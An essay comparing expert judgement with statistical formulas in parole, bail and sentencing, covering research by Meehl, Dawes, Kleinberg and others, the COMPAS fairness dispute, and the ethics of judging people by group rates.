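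In these tables, experts often did worse than formulas and seldom did better, but the two were level in a large share of the comparisons, so "formulas beat experts" is a slightly careless summary. Grove and Meehl would choose the formula when the two tie because it is usually cheaper. That makes sense for scoring a personality test, but less for an insurer or a court, which also has to pay for updates and appeals.

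### Equal weights and noisy experts

Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, found that a formula can predict better than people without carefully chosen weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he put the predictors on a common scale, made sure that a higher value on each meant a higher predicted outcome, and added them up with equal weights. In one of his examples, people's predictions of graduate students' grades had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Equal weights reached 0.60, and weights fitted to one group of students and tested on another reached 0.57.

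Equal weights do well partly because good signs tend to occur together. A student with high test scores usually has good school grades too, so most sensible weightings put students in nearly the same order, while fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample. However, Grove and Meehl found that simple sums of raw scores performed worse than fitted formulas. Differences in scale may explain some of this, because adding a test marked out of 800 to a grade marked out of 4 gives the test nearly all the weight. With either method, experts are still important for choosing which facts to consider and judging whether each makes the outcome more or less likely, but they are worse at combining those facts.

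One reason is noise, meaning that experts disagree with one another about the same case, and with themselves on another day. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collected evidence of it in *Noise* (2021). In one study, 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The average prison term was seven years, and two judges picked at random would differ by 3.8 years on average. These judges all had the same written description of each offender, whereas some of the disagreement among Houston's magistrates may have come from facts missing from the court's data.

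Dawes's grades example also shows how much noise can reduce accuracy. He fitted a formula to the judges' own predictions, without using the real grades. The formula reflected their beliefs about which facts mattered, including the mistaken ones, but applied them the same way every time. Its predictions correlated with the real grades at 0.50, against 0.33 for the judges' own predictions.

### Why the best forecast is a rate

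Recht thinks the formulas' success follows almost by definition from the way researchers keep score. His argument comes from decision theory of the 1940s. Suppose each person *i* has recorded data *xᵢ* and an outcome *yᵢ*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster makes a prediction *pᵢ*, and a function *S*(*p*, *y*) sets the penalty for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*. Over *N* people, the forecaster's result is

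average penalty = (1/*N*) × Σ *S*(*pᵢ*, *yᵢ*)

Now group together everyone whose recorded data are identical, and call each set of data a profile. The forecaster has only the data to go on, so everyone with profile *x* must get the same prediction, *p*(*x*). Let *nₓ* be the number of people with that profile, and *qₓ* the share of them for whom the event happens. Collecting the terms for each profile gives

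average penalty = Σ (*nₓ*/*N*) × [*qₓ* × *S*(*p*(*x*), 1) + (1 − *qₓ*) × *S*(*p*(*x*), 0)]

where the sum now runs over profiles. The forecaster can choose *p*(*x*) for one profile without affecting any other, so the way to get the lowest total is to make each bracket as small as possible. Apart from the prediction, a bracket contains only *qₓ* and the penalty function. The best prediction for a profile therefore depends on how often the event happens to people with that profile, and on nothing else about them.

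A common penalty is the squared error, (*p* − *y*)², known as the Brier score. Its expected value is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecast does not affect the second term, and the first is zero when *p* equals *q*. If 30 of 100 prisoners with the same profile will violate parole, predicting 30 per cent for all of them gives an average penalty of 0.21. A psychiatrist might instead predict 10 per cent for half of them and 50 per cent for the other half, though nothing distinguishes the two groups. Those predictions also average 30 per cent, but their average penalty is 0.25, with the extra 0.04 due to noise.

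The same thing happens with yes-or-no predictions. Predicting success for all 100 prisoners produces 30 errors. A psychiatrist who knows that about 30 will fail but can't tell which ones, and names 30 anyway, will on average name 21 men who would have succeeded and miss 21 who fail, making 42 errors in total.

The algebra identifies the best predictions once all the outcomes are known. A working formula has to estimate the rates from earlier cases, and those estimates can be poor. Twenty-one yes-or-no factors produce more than two million possible profiles, and Burgess had data on only 3,000 men, so he could not count a rate for each profile. He assumed instead that every factor deserved one point. If that assumption had been bad enough, a psychiatrist might have beaten him. The experiments still matter because they show that even crude estimates are usually good enough to match or beat an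 expert.

### Conditions for the result

The derivation requires the expert and the formula to have the same recorded data. An expert who notices something else about a prisoner can divide the prisoners who share his profile into smaller groups with different rates, and could then predict better than the formula. Sarbin's counsellors had the chance to use extra information and gained nothing from it, but that result doesn't show that other experts would also fail to benefit.

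The list of possible outcomes must also be short. A parole board can count how often men with a given record break their parole, because every case ends in one of the same two outcomes, but it cannot use a rate to find out what would help one of them rebuild his life.

Success also has to mean success on average. A forecaster with the lowest average penalty can still be badly wrong about particular people. Meehl quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who denied that a group's rate could give any one member's chances. Allport's objection is mainly to judging people by their group, and it does not change the averages.

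Finally, the future has to resemble the past. Stevenson and Cox report that two Illinois prisons used Burgess's method unchanged from 1934 until at least 1940, and a third used it into the 1950s. By then a depression and a world war had changed the work a released man could expect to find. Recht points out that some medical risk scores stay the same for decades although they lose accuracy within years. Experts also fail in completely new situations, because their experience comes from the past too. But a parole officer may hear that the local factory has closed and take that into account, whereas somebody has to revise a printed table to reflect the closure.

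### Broken legs and the break-even rule

Practitioners often told Grove and Meehl that the dispute was needless because practitioners used both methods. This does not help when the methods disagree. If the score predicts a parole violation and the psychiatrist predicts success, the parole board has to act on one prediction or the other.

Meehl gave an example of a good reason to depart from the formula. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that should ignore the 90 per cent and predict that he will stay at home. Meehl doubted that clinicians often have such facts. Unlike a broken leg, a psychiatrist's feeling that a prisoner has changed is hard to verify and leaves the prediction uncertain.

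An expert's overrides make a formula's yes-or-no predictions more accurate only if the expert reverses more wrong predictions than right ones. Suppose a formula makes predictions about 1,000 people and gets 800 right, and an expert reverses 100 of the 1,000 predictions. Each reversal either corrects a wrong prediction or makes a right one wrong, so the overrides help only if more than 50 of those 100 predictions were wrong.

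| Formula's errors among the 100 overridden cases | Predictions corrected | Predictions spoilt | Correct out of 1,000 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 740 |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 780 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 800 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 820 |

In the first row, the expert does no better than choosing cases at random. In the second, the formula is wrong twice as often in the chosen cases as it is overall, so the expert can spot some of its mistakes, but the overrides still reduce accuracy. Overrides help only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden. The better the formula, the harder this is. If it were right 95 per cent of the time, the expert would have to find cases in which its errors were more than ten times as common as usual.

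The one-half rule treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Suppose a needless detention is three times as bad as a missed hearing. A judge who overrides the formula to release people then does more good than harm if the formula is wrong about more than a quarter of them, while a judge who overrides it to detain people does more good than harm only if it is wrong about more than three quarters. Some overrides can therefore improve a court's decisions even though they make its predictions less accurate.

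An expert can also adjust a probability without reversing it. Under the squared-error penalty, moving a forecast helps if the true rate among such cases is closer to the new figure than to the old one. For example, the woman who missed her court date because she was in labour had a record that gave her a 30 per cent chance of missing the next one. Lowering such forecasts to 10 per cent improves them if people with explanations like hers miss court less than 20 per cent of the time. Meeting that condition is much easier than predicting correctly which of them will come. This suggests that an institution will lose less accuracy by letting officials adjust a score than by asking them to accept or reject it.

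### Counting the exceptions

Recht calls the contest between clinicians and formulas a rigged game. Once everyone agrees to grade forecasts by their average penalty over recorded outcomes, the grading determines what the best forecast is, which he calls metrical determinism. But a doctor or a judge may be pursuing benefits that nobody records, and the person affected cares more about their own result than about the average. Recht accepts the evidence that formulas forecast better, but for these reasons he wants people to be careful about which discretion they take away from officials.

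He is right that the result depends heavily on the choice of measure, but that does not excuse the experts' results on the measure they were working to. The psychiatrists in Illinois were trying to predict parole violations, and adding up 21 points did about as well or better. If an institution wants its officials to achieve something besides an accurate forecast, it should say what that is. Otherwise, an official can defend any poor record by appealing to benefits that nobody can check.

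When a clinician insists that a case is different, Meehl proposed recording each such claim and comparing how often the resulting predictions come true with the table's record. If the clinician still does worse than the table, Meehl would ignore the claim. In this way, he wrote, "always the actuary will have the final word". Clinicians don't have to explain how they know, so the test is fair to someone with a real gift that they can't put into words.

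Judging whether someone's overrides are better than chance requires enough cases. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 12 out of 20 predictions right about a quarter of the time, so 12 good overrides out of 20 are weak evidence of skill. Sixty out of 100 would be much better evidence, because coin tosses would do that well only about 3% of the time. A magistrate who overrides a score five times a year would need 20 years to collect 100 cases.

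The institution must also be able to find out what happened, but the decision itself determines whose outcomes it can observe, a problem known as selective labels. Meehl's tally can include the people a judge releases against the formula's advice, but not those the judge jails when the formula advised release, because no one can observe what they would have done if released.

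## Measuring the comparison on real decisions: judges and risk scores

Most researchers who tested Meehl's claim graded experts and formulas only on cases with known outcomes. A court can't simply compare a risk score with its own judges this way, because the judges' decisions determined which outcomes it could record. The judges may also have aims that the score doesn't account for. Economists and statisticians have found partial solutions to both problems, mostly by studying bail.

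### What the jailed would have done

Suppose judges see 1,000 defendants, release 700 and jail 300. Of the 700 released, 140 (20 per cent) fail to appear in court. Had the judges released everyone, the failure rate would have been 14 per cent (140 in 1,000) if all 300 jailed defendants had come to court, and 44 per cent (440 in 1,000) if none had. The court's records are consistent with any rate in that range.

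To estimate what jailed people would have done if released, analysts often assume they would have behaved like released people with the same record. That works if the judges chose at random among people with the same record. But if a judge jailed someone who talked in the hearing about leaving the state, that person was riskier than the file suggests. The assumption therefore makes an algorithm look too good whenever judges are good at noticing risks that the data leave out.

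The court lacks outcomes only for the people its judges jailed, which makes the comparison easier. A tool might also release 700 people, but jail 100 of those the judges released and free 100 of those they jailed. The court knows that 50 of the first 100 failed to appear, and the tool forecasts that 10 of the second 100 would. If the forecast is right, failures drop from 140 to 100, but if all of the second 100 would have failed, they rise to 190. The tool does better than the judges as long as fewer than 50 of the second 100 would have failed. The court can then consider whether its judges are so good at spotting risk the tool misses that half of the people with a 10 per cent forecast would have failed.

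### Aims that the score leaves out

A comparison can also go wrong because the judge cares about something besides the outcome the score predicts. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) calls this omitted payoff bias and uses sentencing as an example. A judge may accurately predict that a remorseful defendant is likely to reoffend and still give a short sentence, because sentences also serve retribution and deterrence. A formula that predicts reoffending better than the judge would therefore not necessarily sentence better.

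The researchers chose bail because the law narrows the judge's aims. In New York, judges were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court. Judges might still care about racial disparities or violence, so the researchers had to check that an algorithm wasn't reducing missed hearings by making either of these worse. They think the older contests between experts and formulas largely ignored selective labels and paid too little attention to omitted payoffs, which makes it hard to know how robust those results are.

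### Lenient and strict judges in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues studied 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 who faced a release decision. Judges released 73.6 per cent of them, and 15.2 per cent of those released failed to appear in court. The researchers trained a model made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and tested it on cases outside its training data. Its AUC was 0.707, which is ordinary for a pretrial tool. But an AUC can't show whether a model would improve decisions, because even an excellent model would add nothing if judges already ranked defendants perfectly by risk, while a weak one would help if they released people at random.

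The model gave the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants a 62.6 per cent chance of failing to appear. Judges released 48.5 per cent of this group, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear. A judge who thinks jail is terrible might knowingly accept such a risk, so these releases are not necessarily mistakes, even if they look like them.

To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers relied on the fact that defendants are assigned to whichever judge is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see similar people. If judges rank defendants' risk the same way and differ only in how much risk they accept, a strict judge should jail everyone a lenient judge would, and then the riskiest of the rest. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. All the extra detentions could have come from the riskiest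 12 per cent of defendants, but only a third did. The extra detentions reduced failures to appear by 9.9 per cent. Jailing the same number of extra defendants, starting with those at highest risk in the model's forecasts, would have reduced failures by 20.1 per cent.

This comparison only adds detentions among people whom the lenient judges released, so it doesn't require guessing what jailed people would have done. But it assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at using information missing from the data, and the researchers offer evidence for that.

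Their best-known result needs a stronger assumption, that jailed people would have behaved like released people with similar records. On that basis, they simulated releasing everyone in order of predicted risk. In the published version, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, the model could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more failures to appear. The working paper reports similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges know that isn't in the data. Violent crime also fell in the simulation, and the model could produce gains while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. In data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large American counties, the gains were smaller, at 18.8 per cent less crime or 24.5 per cent fewer people in jail.

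I find the lenient-and-strict comparison more convincing than these headline figures, but neither shows what would happen if a court gave judges the model's forecasts. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this, and present the simulation as a measure of how much room there is for improvement.

They also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions and released people in the order it gave. This model did better than the judges, just as Dawes's formula had done better than the people whose predictions it copied. On average, then, judges made worse decisions when they departed from their usual pattern. They were also too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk people facing serious ones.

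### Which judges override well

Some judges may decide well even if the average judge does not. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data while assuming less about what judges want. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he estimates that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that letting the algorithm make only the decisions in which judges made such mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether it was better to let the algorithm make every decision depended on how one weighs jail against missed hearings.

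Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who had a risk score and often overrode it. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. Some of those low scorers had been jailed, so the researchers could not observe how they would have behaved if released. They instead looked at how misconduct among low scorers changed from strict to lenient judges, and extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases them all.

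Measured this way, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges chose overrides no better than chance. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. This is roughly the tally of exceptions that Meehl wanted, but it also covers people whose outcomes the court never sees.

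The good and bad overriders used the recorded facts in much the same way and overrode about equally often. They differed in what they did with everything else:

- The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little.
- They became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else, while on release, had been arrested for a serious violent offence.
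- In a survey they put far more importance on demographic factors such as race. The better judges cared more about mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail.
- The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The study included only 62 judges, so the better group is about six people, and I wouldn't recruit judges based on this list. The main result is more robust because it holds under several definitions of misconduct and several ways of extending the trend. It still depends on that extrapolation and on the assumption that judges aimed only to prevent misconduct, as the law required.

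### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial in Dane County avoids much of this inference. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. In randomly selected cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail. Defendants didn't know whether the judge had it, so it could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision. Overall, defendants missed a court date in 18 per cent of cases, were arrested again in 25 per cent and were arrested again for violence in 5 per cent.

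| Judge's decision and PSA's recommendation | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Both cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Judge signature bond, PSA cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge cash bail, PSA signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

Showing the judge the PSA raised agreement with it from about 70 to 75.5 per cent of cases. To find out whether the decisions also got better, the researchers had to compare errors that nobody could count directly, which randomisation makes possible. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, the same unknown number would come to court if released. The judge releases 560 of the people who would come to court in the first group, without the score, and 570 in the second, with it. The judge therefore imposes bail needlessly on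 ten fewer people in the second group, whatever the unknown number is.

Showing the judge the PSA made no statistically significant difference to false positives, false negatives or total errors, for any of the three outcomes. The same was true within each race and sex.

The PSA never set bail on its own, but the table shows how the researchers could still assess that arrangement. In the first column, the judge and the PSA disagreed in 284 cases. The judge released 195 of these people, so their behaviour is on record, but how the other 89 would have behaved if released is unknown. If at least 90 of the 195 behaved well, following the PSA would have led to more needless bail than the judge's decisions did, even if all 89 would also have behaved well. Using their full method, which gives tighter limits, the researchers found that the PSA alone produced substantially more false positives than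 the judge, especially for non-white defendants. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant.

Whether this makes the judge better depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed hearings, the judge alone clearly does better if a needless bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. For violent arrests, the threshold is only 0.35. Below those ratios, the data don't show which is better. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

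This result may be compatible with the New York one, because Kleinberg and colleagues compared their model with judges at the same release rate, while in Dane County the PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. In the first column, the PSA recommended cash bail in 36.5 per cent of cases, and the judge imposed it in 25.2 per cent. Some of the extra false positives must come from the county's threshold, and a more lenient one might have removed them. The New York model was also trained on local data, whereas the PSA uses the same points everywhere. The trial is good evidence against letting this formula decide bail at this threshold, but weaker evidence about how well the PSA ranks people. The researchers call their analysis of these interim data an illustration of the method.

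### A second trial, in Utah

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report a similar trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. The judges there were harsher than the PSA. When judges decided without the PSA, 52.7 per cent of all cases ended in cash bail although the PSA would have recommended release. When they had the PSA, the figure was 46.1 per cent. Utah judges made this first decision from a file, with no hearing, so the researchers could obtain everything the judge had read, including the police officer's account of the arrest. Selective labels are much easier to handle when the analyst has all the information the judge had.

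The more harm one attributes to cash bail, the wider the range of other assumptions under which judges did better with the PSA. The researchers add that two defendants can have the same risk score even if cash bail would prevent a new arrest for only one of them.

### Tests of language models

The Dane County researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to choose bail or release. It imposed needless bail substantially more often than the judge and made more errors overall. The researchers told it to avoid both unnecessary jail and excessive risk but didn't say how to weigh one against the other, so the model had to set its own threshold.

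That test dates from 2024. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) summarises later work on reoffending by Mallari and colleagues, in which language models generally did worse than the alternatives and prompts meant to reduce bias had unintended effects. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) got a better result on a different task, giving GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which was legally irrelevant but swayed the judges. But this experiment tested how the law was applied, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o can predict which defendants will return to court if released on bail.

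Llama 3 and GPT-4o are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. But a stronger model may extract little more from a dozen facts about criminal history, so a useful new trial would also give it police reports and recordings of hearings.

### What scores have changed in practice

Scores can influence judges without improving results. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40 per cent in marginal cases. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before a vote, judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behaviour.

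The evidence on sentencing is thinner. Virginia introduced a risk score in 2003 to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac estimate that if judges had followed it consistently, sentences would have been shorter and imprisonment less common, with slightly more reoffending. They had to assume that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, judges often departed from its recommendations, with Black defendants receiving longer sentences, and the score influenced judges less over time.

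A score can also interact badly with judges' existing beliefs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants. Adding risk information lowered the chance of imprisonment for affluent defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 per cent, but raised it for poor ones from 45.8 to 61.2 per cent. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies, also in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, found small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending after the introduction of risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

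### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

The best-known dispute about a court tool concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk score that judges may consider at sentencing under the Wisconsin ruling in *State v. Loomis*. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) recounts that the tool's overall error rate was similar for Black and white defendants. But among people who were not arrested again, ProPublica calculated that COMPAS had classed 44.9 per cent of Black defendants as high-risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a high score meant about the same chance of re-arrest for both groups.

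Both sides could be right, because the two standards conflict when one group has a higher re-arrest rate. The table shows two invented tools, each applied to 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. Of these, 500 people in group A and 200 in group B are later re-arrested. Both tools flag 60 per cent of those re-arrested in each group.

| Tool and group | Flagged as high-risk | Flagged and arrested again | Share of flagged people arrested again | Share of people not arrested again who were flagged |
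|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1, group A | 500 | 300 | 60% | 40% |
| Tool 1, group B | 200 | 120 | 60% | 10% |
| Tool 2, group A | 400 | 300 | 75% | 20% |
| Tool 2, group B | 280 | 120 | 43% | 20% |

Tool 1 has equal predictive value, meaning that the people it flags pose the same risk in both groups, but it is four times as likely to flag a harmless person in group A as one in group B. Tool 2 has equal false positive rates, but the people it flags in group B pose much less risk than those it flags in group A.

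The conflict follows from how the quantities are defined. Let *p* be the share of a group arrested again, *t* the share of those people whom the tool flags, and *v* the share of flagged people arrested again. Out of *N* people, the tool correctly flags *tpN*, so it flags *tpN*/*v* in total, and *tpN*(1 − *v*)/*v* of those flags are wrong. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who are not arrested again gives

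false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *t*

If *v* and *t* are the same for both groups but *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the tool flags nobody correctly or makes no false positives. A designer can equalise *v* and the false positive rate instead, but then *t* must differ, so the tool misses a larger share of future arrests in one group.

Judges face the same conflict, so a court can't avoid it by giving up risk scores. The conflict is just harder to see in judges' decisions, because no one can count how many of the people they jailed would have stayed out of trouble if released.

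The arithmetic doesn't justify every gap either. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, cites the point that if police concentrate on certain groups, those groups will be over-represented in police records. Part of the difference in *p* may then reflect policing instead of behaviour. Predicting missed court dates carries less of this risk. Unequal false positive rates also matter much less if a high score leads to text reminders, where a false positive is a minor nuisance, than if it leads to jail.

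Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that people with little or no criminal-justice expertise predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS did, and that a formula using two facts matched its accuracy of roughly 65 per cent, as *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) recounts. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got nearly the same result when they repeated the experiment, in which participants learned after each case whether they had been right. Without that feedback, the algorithms were clearly more accurate than the participants, and they also did better on three other datasets. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback, so the amateurs' success doesn't show that judges would match the algorithm. The accuracy of the two-fact formula does suggest that courts shouldn't pay much for a secret formula.

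### What to demand of a tool

A court or other institution should first ask for a test on its own recent cases. Models that predict reoffending don't transfer well between places and need local retraining, according to another study that *From Arraignment to Resolution* summarises. The test should compare the tool with the staff at the same rate of detention or refusal, because otherwise a difference in harshness can look like a difference in skill. If the institution wants a different rate, it should state how bad it thinks each type of error is and set the threshold accordingly.

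The vendor should also say what it assumed about people whose outcomes nobody saw. Besides a single figure such as "25 per cent fewer missed hearings", the institution needs the best and worst cases, and how high the failure rate among the people the tool would newly release would have to be for its advantage to disappear. It should also see the errors for each group alongside the base rates, and results for outcomes that the staff care about but the tool wasn't trained to predict.

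Even a tool that passes may make no difference once staff have it, so the institution should show them its scores in randomly chosen cases before adopting it everywhere. The trial has to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in missed hearings from 20 to 18 per cent of released defendants, a court would need about 6,000 released people in each group, several times as many as in Dane County. A small court could share a trial with its neighbours. If it can't run one, it can still record each override and the reason for it, and after some years the records may show which judges override the score well enough to be allowed to continue.

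## Whether a person may be judged by what others like them did

Even if a risk score passed all these tests, a defendant could still object, "I deserve a decision about my case, not about people like me." The score does rest on what other people did, as Jorgensen points out in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*.

A person who objects to a court judging her by what others like her did may mean one of three things. She may mean that other people's behaviour is no evidence about her. She may mean that the court left out facts about her that would have changed the forecast. Or she may accept the forecast as the best anyone could make, but object that the court treated her as bound to do what people like her do, when what she does is up to her.

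### Allport and Hill

In 1942 Gordon Allport objected to judging individuals by group rates, in a passage that Meehl quoted and Recht reproduces at length. Suppose 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes offend again. Allport denied that a particular delinquent from this group therefore has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. He argued that the delinquent will either offend again or go straight, and that anyone who knew all the causes in his case could predict which, barring accidents. Because "psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial", Allport held, the delinquent's chances depend on the pattern of his own life.

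Allport describes what a forecaster who knew all the causes could do, but no parole board knows them all, and it has to act on what it knows now. If it knows nothing that distinguishes this delinquent from the group, the group's rate is still its best forecast, even if his future is already fixed. Recht also notices that Allport keeps talking about the delinquent's "chances", an odd word for something that is certain either way.

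The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, an early champion of randomised trials, answered doctors who made a similar argument. If every patient were unique, he wrote in 1952, doctors couldn't learn how to treat one from what had happened to others. Yet they choose treatments they have seen work before, sometimes in only two or three cases. On this view, the doctor and the statistician differ mainly in how many cases they have. Two successes in three patients fit a true success rate of anything from about 9 to 99 per cent. With 200 successes in 300 patients, the range is about 61 to 72 per cent.

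Hill's reply refutes the claim that past cases are no evidence, but it overstates how much doctors reason like statisticians. A surgeon who meets a condition nobody has described can reason from anatomy, and anyone can predict that a professor with a broken leg will miss the cinema without data on other professors with broken legs. This knowledge also comes from studying other people, but it is knowledge of how bodies work rather than a success rate. Recht places Meehl between Allport and Hill, but closer to Hill.

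### One man, several rates

Allport's doubts do point to a real difficulty, which is deciding whose behaviour to count. Consider a 22-year-old defendant with a steady job, in a court with these invented records:

| Released defendants | Number | Missed court | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |
| In steady work | 3,000 | 360 | 12% |
| Under 25 and in steady work | 400 | 72 | 18% |
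| Under 25, in steady work, and looking after a sick parent | 10 | 4 | 40% |

He belongs to all four groups if he also looks after his sick mother. A court that detains anyone with a risk above 25 per cent would detain him if it used the rate for young men or for young workers with a sick parent, and release him if it used the rate for workers or for young workers. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and even when all the rates are correct, as they are here, they don't determine which one to use.

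Using more facts is usually better, so the third row is a better guide than the first two. But the last row has only ten people in it, and four out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. With a few more facts, the defendant would be alone in his group and there would be no one else's record to predict from, so somebody has to decide how many facts to use.

Jorgensen describes a case in which the choice of comparison group affected a prison sentence. Charles Shonubi was convicted of smuggling heroin into the United States on eight trips, but officials had weighed only what he carried on the last one. The trial court first multiplied that amount by eight. After an appeal, prosecutors estimated the total from the amounts seized from other people caught smuggling the same way at the same airport. The appeal court rejected that too, because the figures were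 about drug trafficking in general and not about Shonubi. One could also ask why he should be compared with couriers at that airport rather than with couriers who had already made the trip several times.

Machine learning doesn't remove the choice of which group to compare a person with. When Manchanda and colleagues modelled the Houston magistrates' decisions, they found 1,188 simple decision trees that fitted one magistrate's decisions about equally well. Equally accurate models may use different facts, so two risk tools with the same AUC could give the same defendant different scores. A magistrate working alone has the same problem, since she may compare a defendant with other young men or with other men who have jobs. A court should therefore be wary of calling 18 per cent "his" risk without saying which group he was compared with.

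### When the court leaves facts out

Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, imagine a head of admissions named Parker who discards an application because the applicant's name, Muhammad, suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen wrote in 2011 that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information about them that is reasonably available, whether or not it is statistical. On this account, Parker does wrong because he barely looks at Muhammad's CV, which he has in his hand. But a judge who ignored an informative risk score would also be failing to treat the defendant as an individual, which is awkward for opponents of such scores.

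Frederick Schauer defends generalisation more broadly in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). Huq cites him for the point that even good judgement often depends on non-spurious generalisations. For instance, a judge who believes an eyewitness because the witness had a clear view in daylight is relying on a generalisation about how often such witnesses are right.

If Lippert-Rasmussen is right, the complaint about omitted facts is a complaint about using too little information, whether a person or an algorithm decides. A nine-factor score leaves out the fact that a woman missed court because she was in labour, but a magistrate who gives her no time to mention it will miss it too. An institution can often answer this complaint by collecting more information. Jorgensen cites Bernard Harcourt's observation that actuarial methods can fit a sentence to a person more closely than broad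 legal categories do. The extra facts may, however, count against the defendant.

Benjamin Eidelson objects that Lippert-Rasmussen reduces a particular wrong, failing to treat someone as an individual, to a breach of a general duty to be careful with evidence. A radiologist who overlooks part of a scan is also careless with relevant information, but few patients would say she had failed to see them as individuals. Eidelson thinks Parker's real fault is ignoring Muhammad's ability to decide for himself how to behave.

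### The chance to differ

Courts are already wary of using statistics to decide what someone has done. Huq explains one reason with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. A friend who walks past and sees blue would have believed something else if the screen had been red. The owner, who is out and knows only the 90% figure, would have guessed blue anyway. Similarly, a court that convicted people based on their group's crime rate would punish them whether or not they had committed the crime, so the threat of punishment would give them no reason to obey the law.

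Huq sees no similar objection to using group rates for forecasts. Governments require seat belts and vaccinations based on population-wide evidence, and he asks why the same kind of evidence shouldn't be enough for bail decisions. One answer is that a seat-belt law puts a small burden on everyone, while detention puts a very large one on a few people because of what others did.

Jorgensen builds her account around that difference. She doubts that merely predicting someone's behaviour is disrespectful. What needs justifying is harming them on the strength of the prediction, and she thinks the right to be treated as an individual is really a right to a fair share of the law's benefits and burdens. Wrongdoing by some people doesn't weaken other people's claim to be free of extra costs, even if they belong to the same group. She therefore sets three conditions for using a fact as a predictor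 in criminal law:

- People must be able to control it.
- They must be able to find out that the authorities use it, and roughly how.
- Any extra burden they can't avoid must be outweighed by benefits to the same people.

The Public Safety Assessment openly counts missed court dates, which can often meet the conditions, and age, which fails the first. Other tools do worse. In *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, Tatiana Dancy (2026) lists financial stress, parental neglect, domestic violence and the criminality of friends or family among the facts that can raise a score, and argues that such tools may treat people as predestined to offend by things they can't influence.

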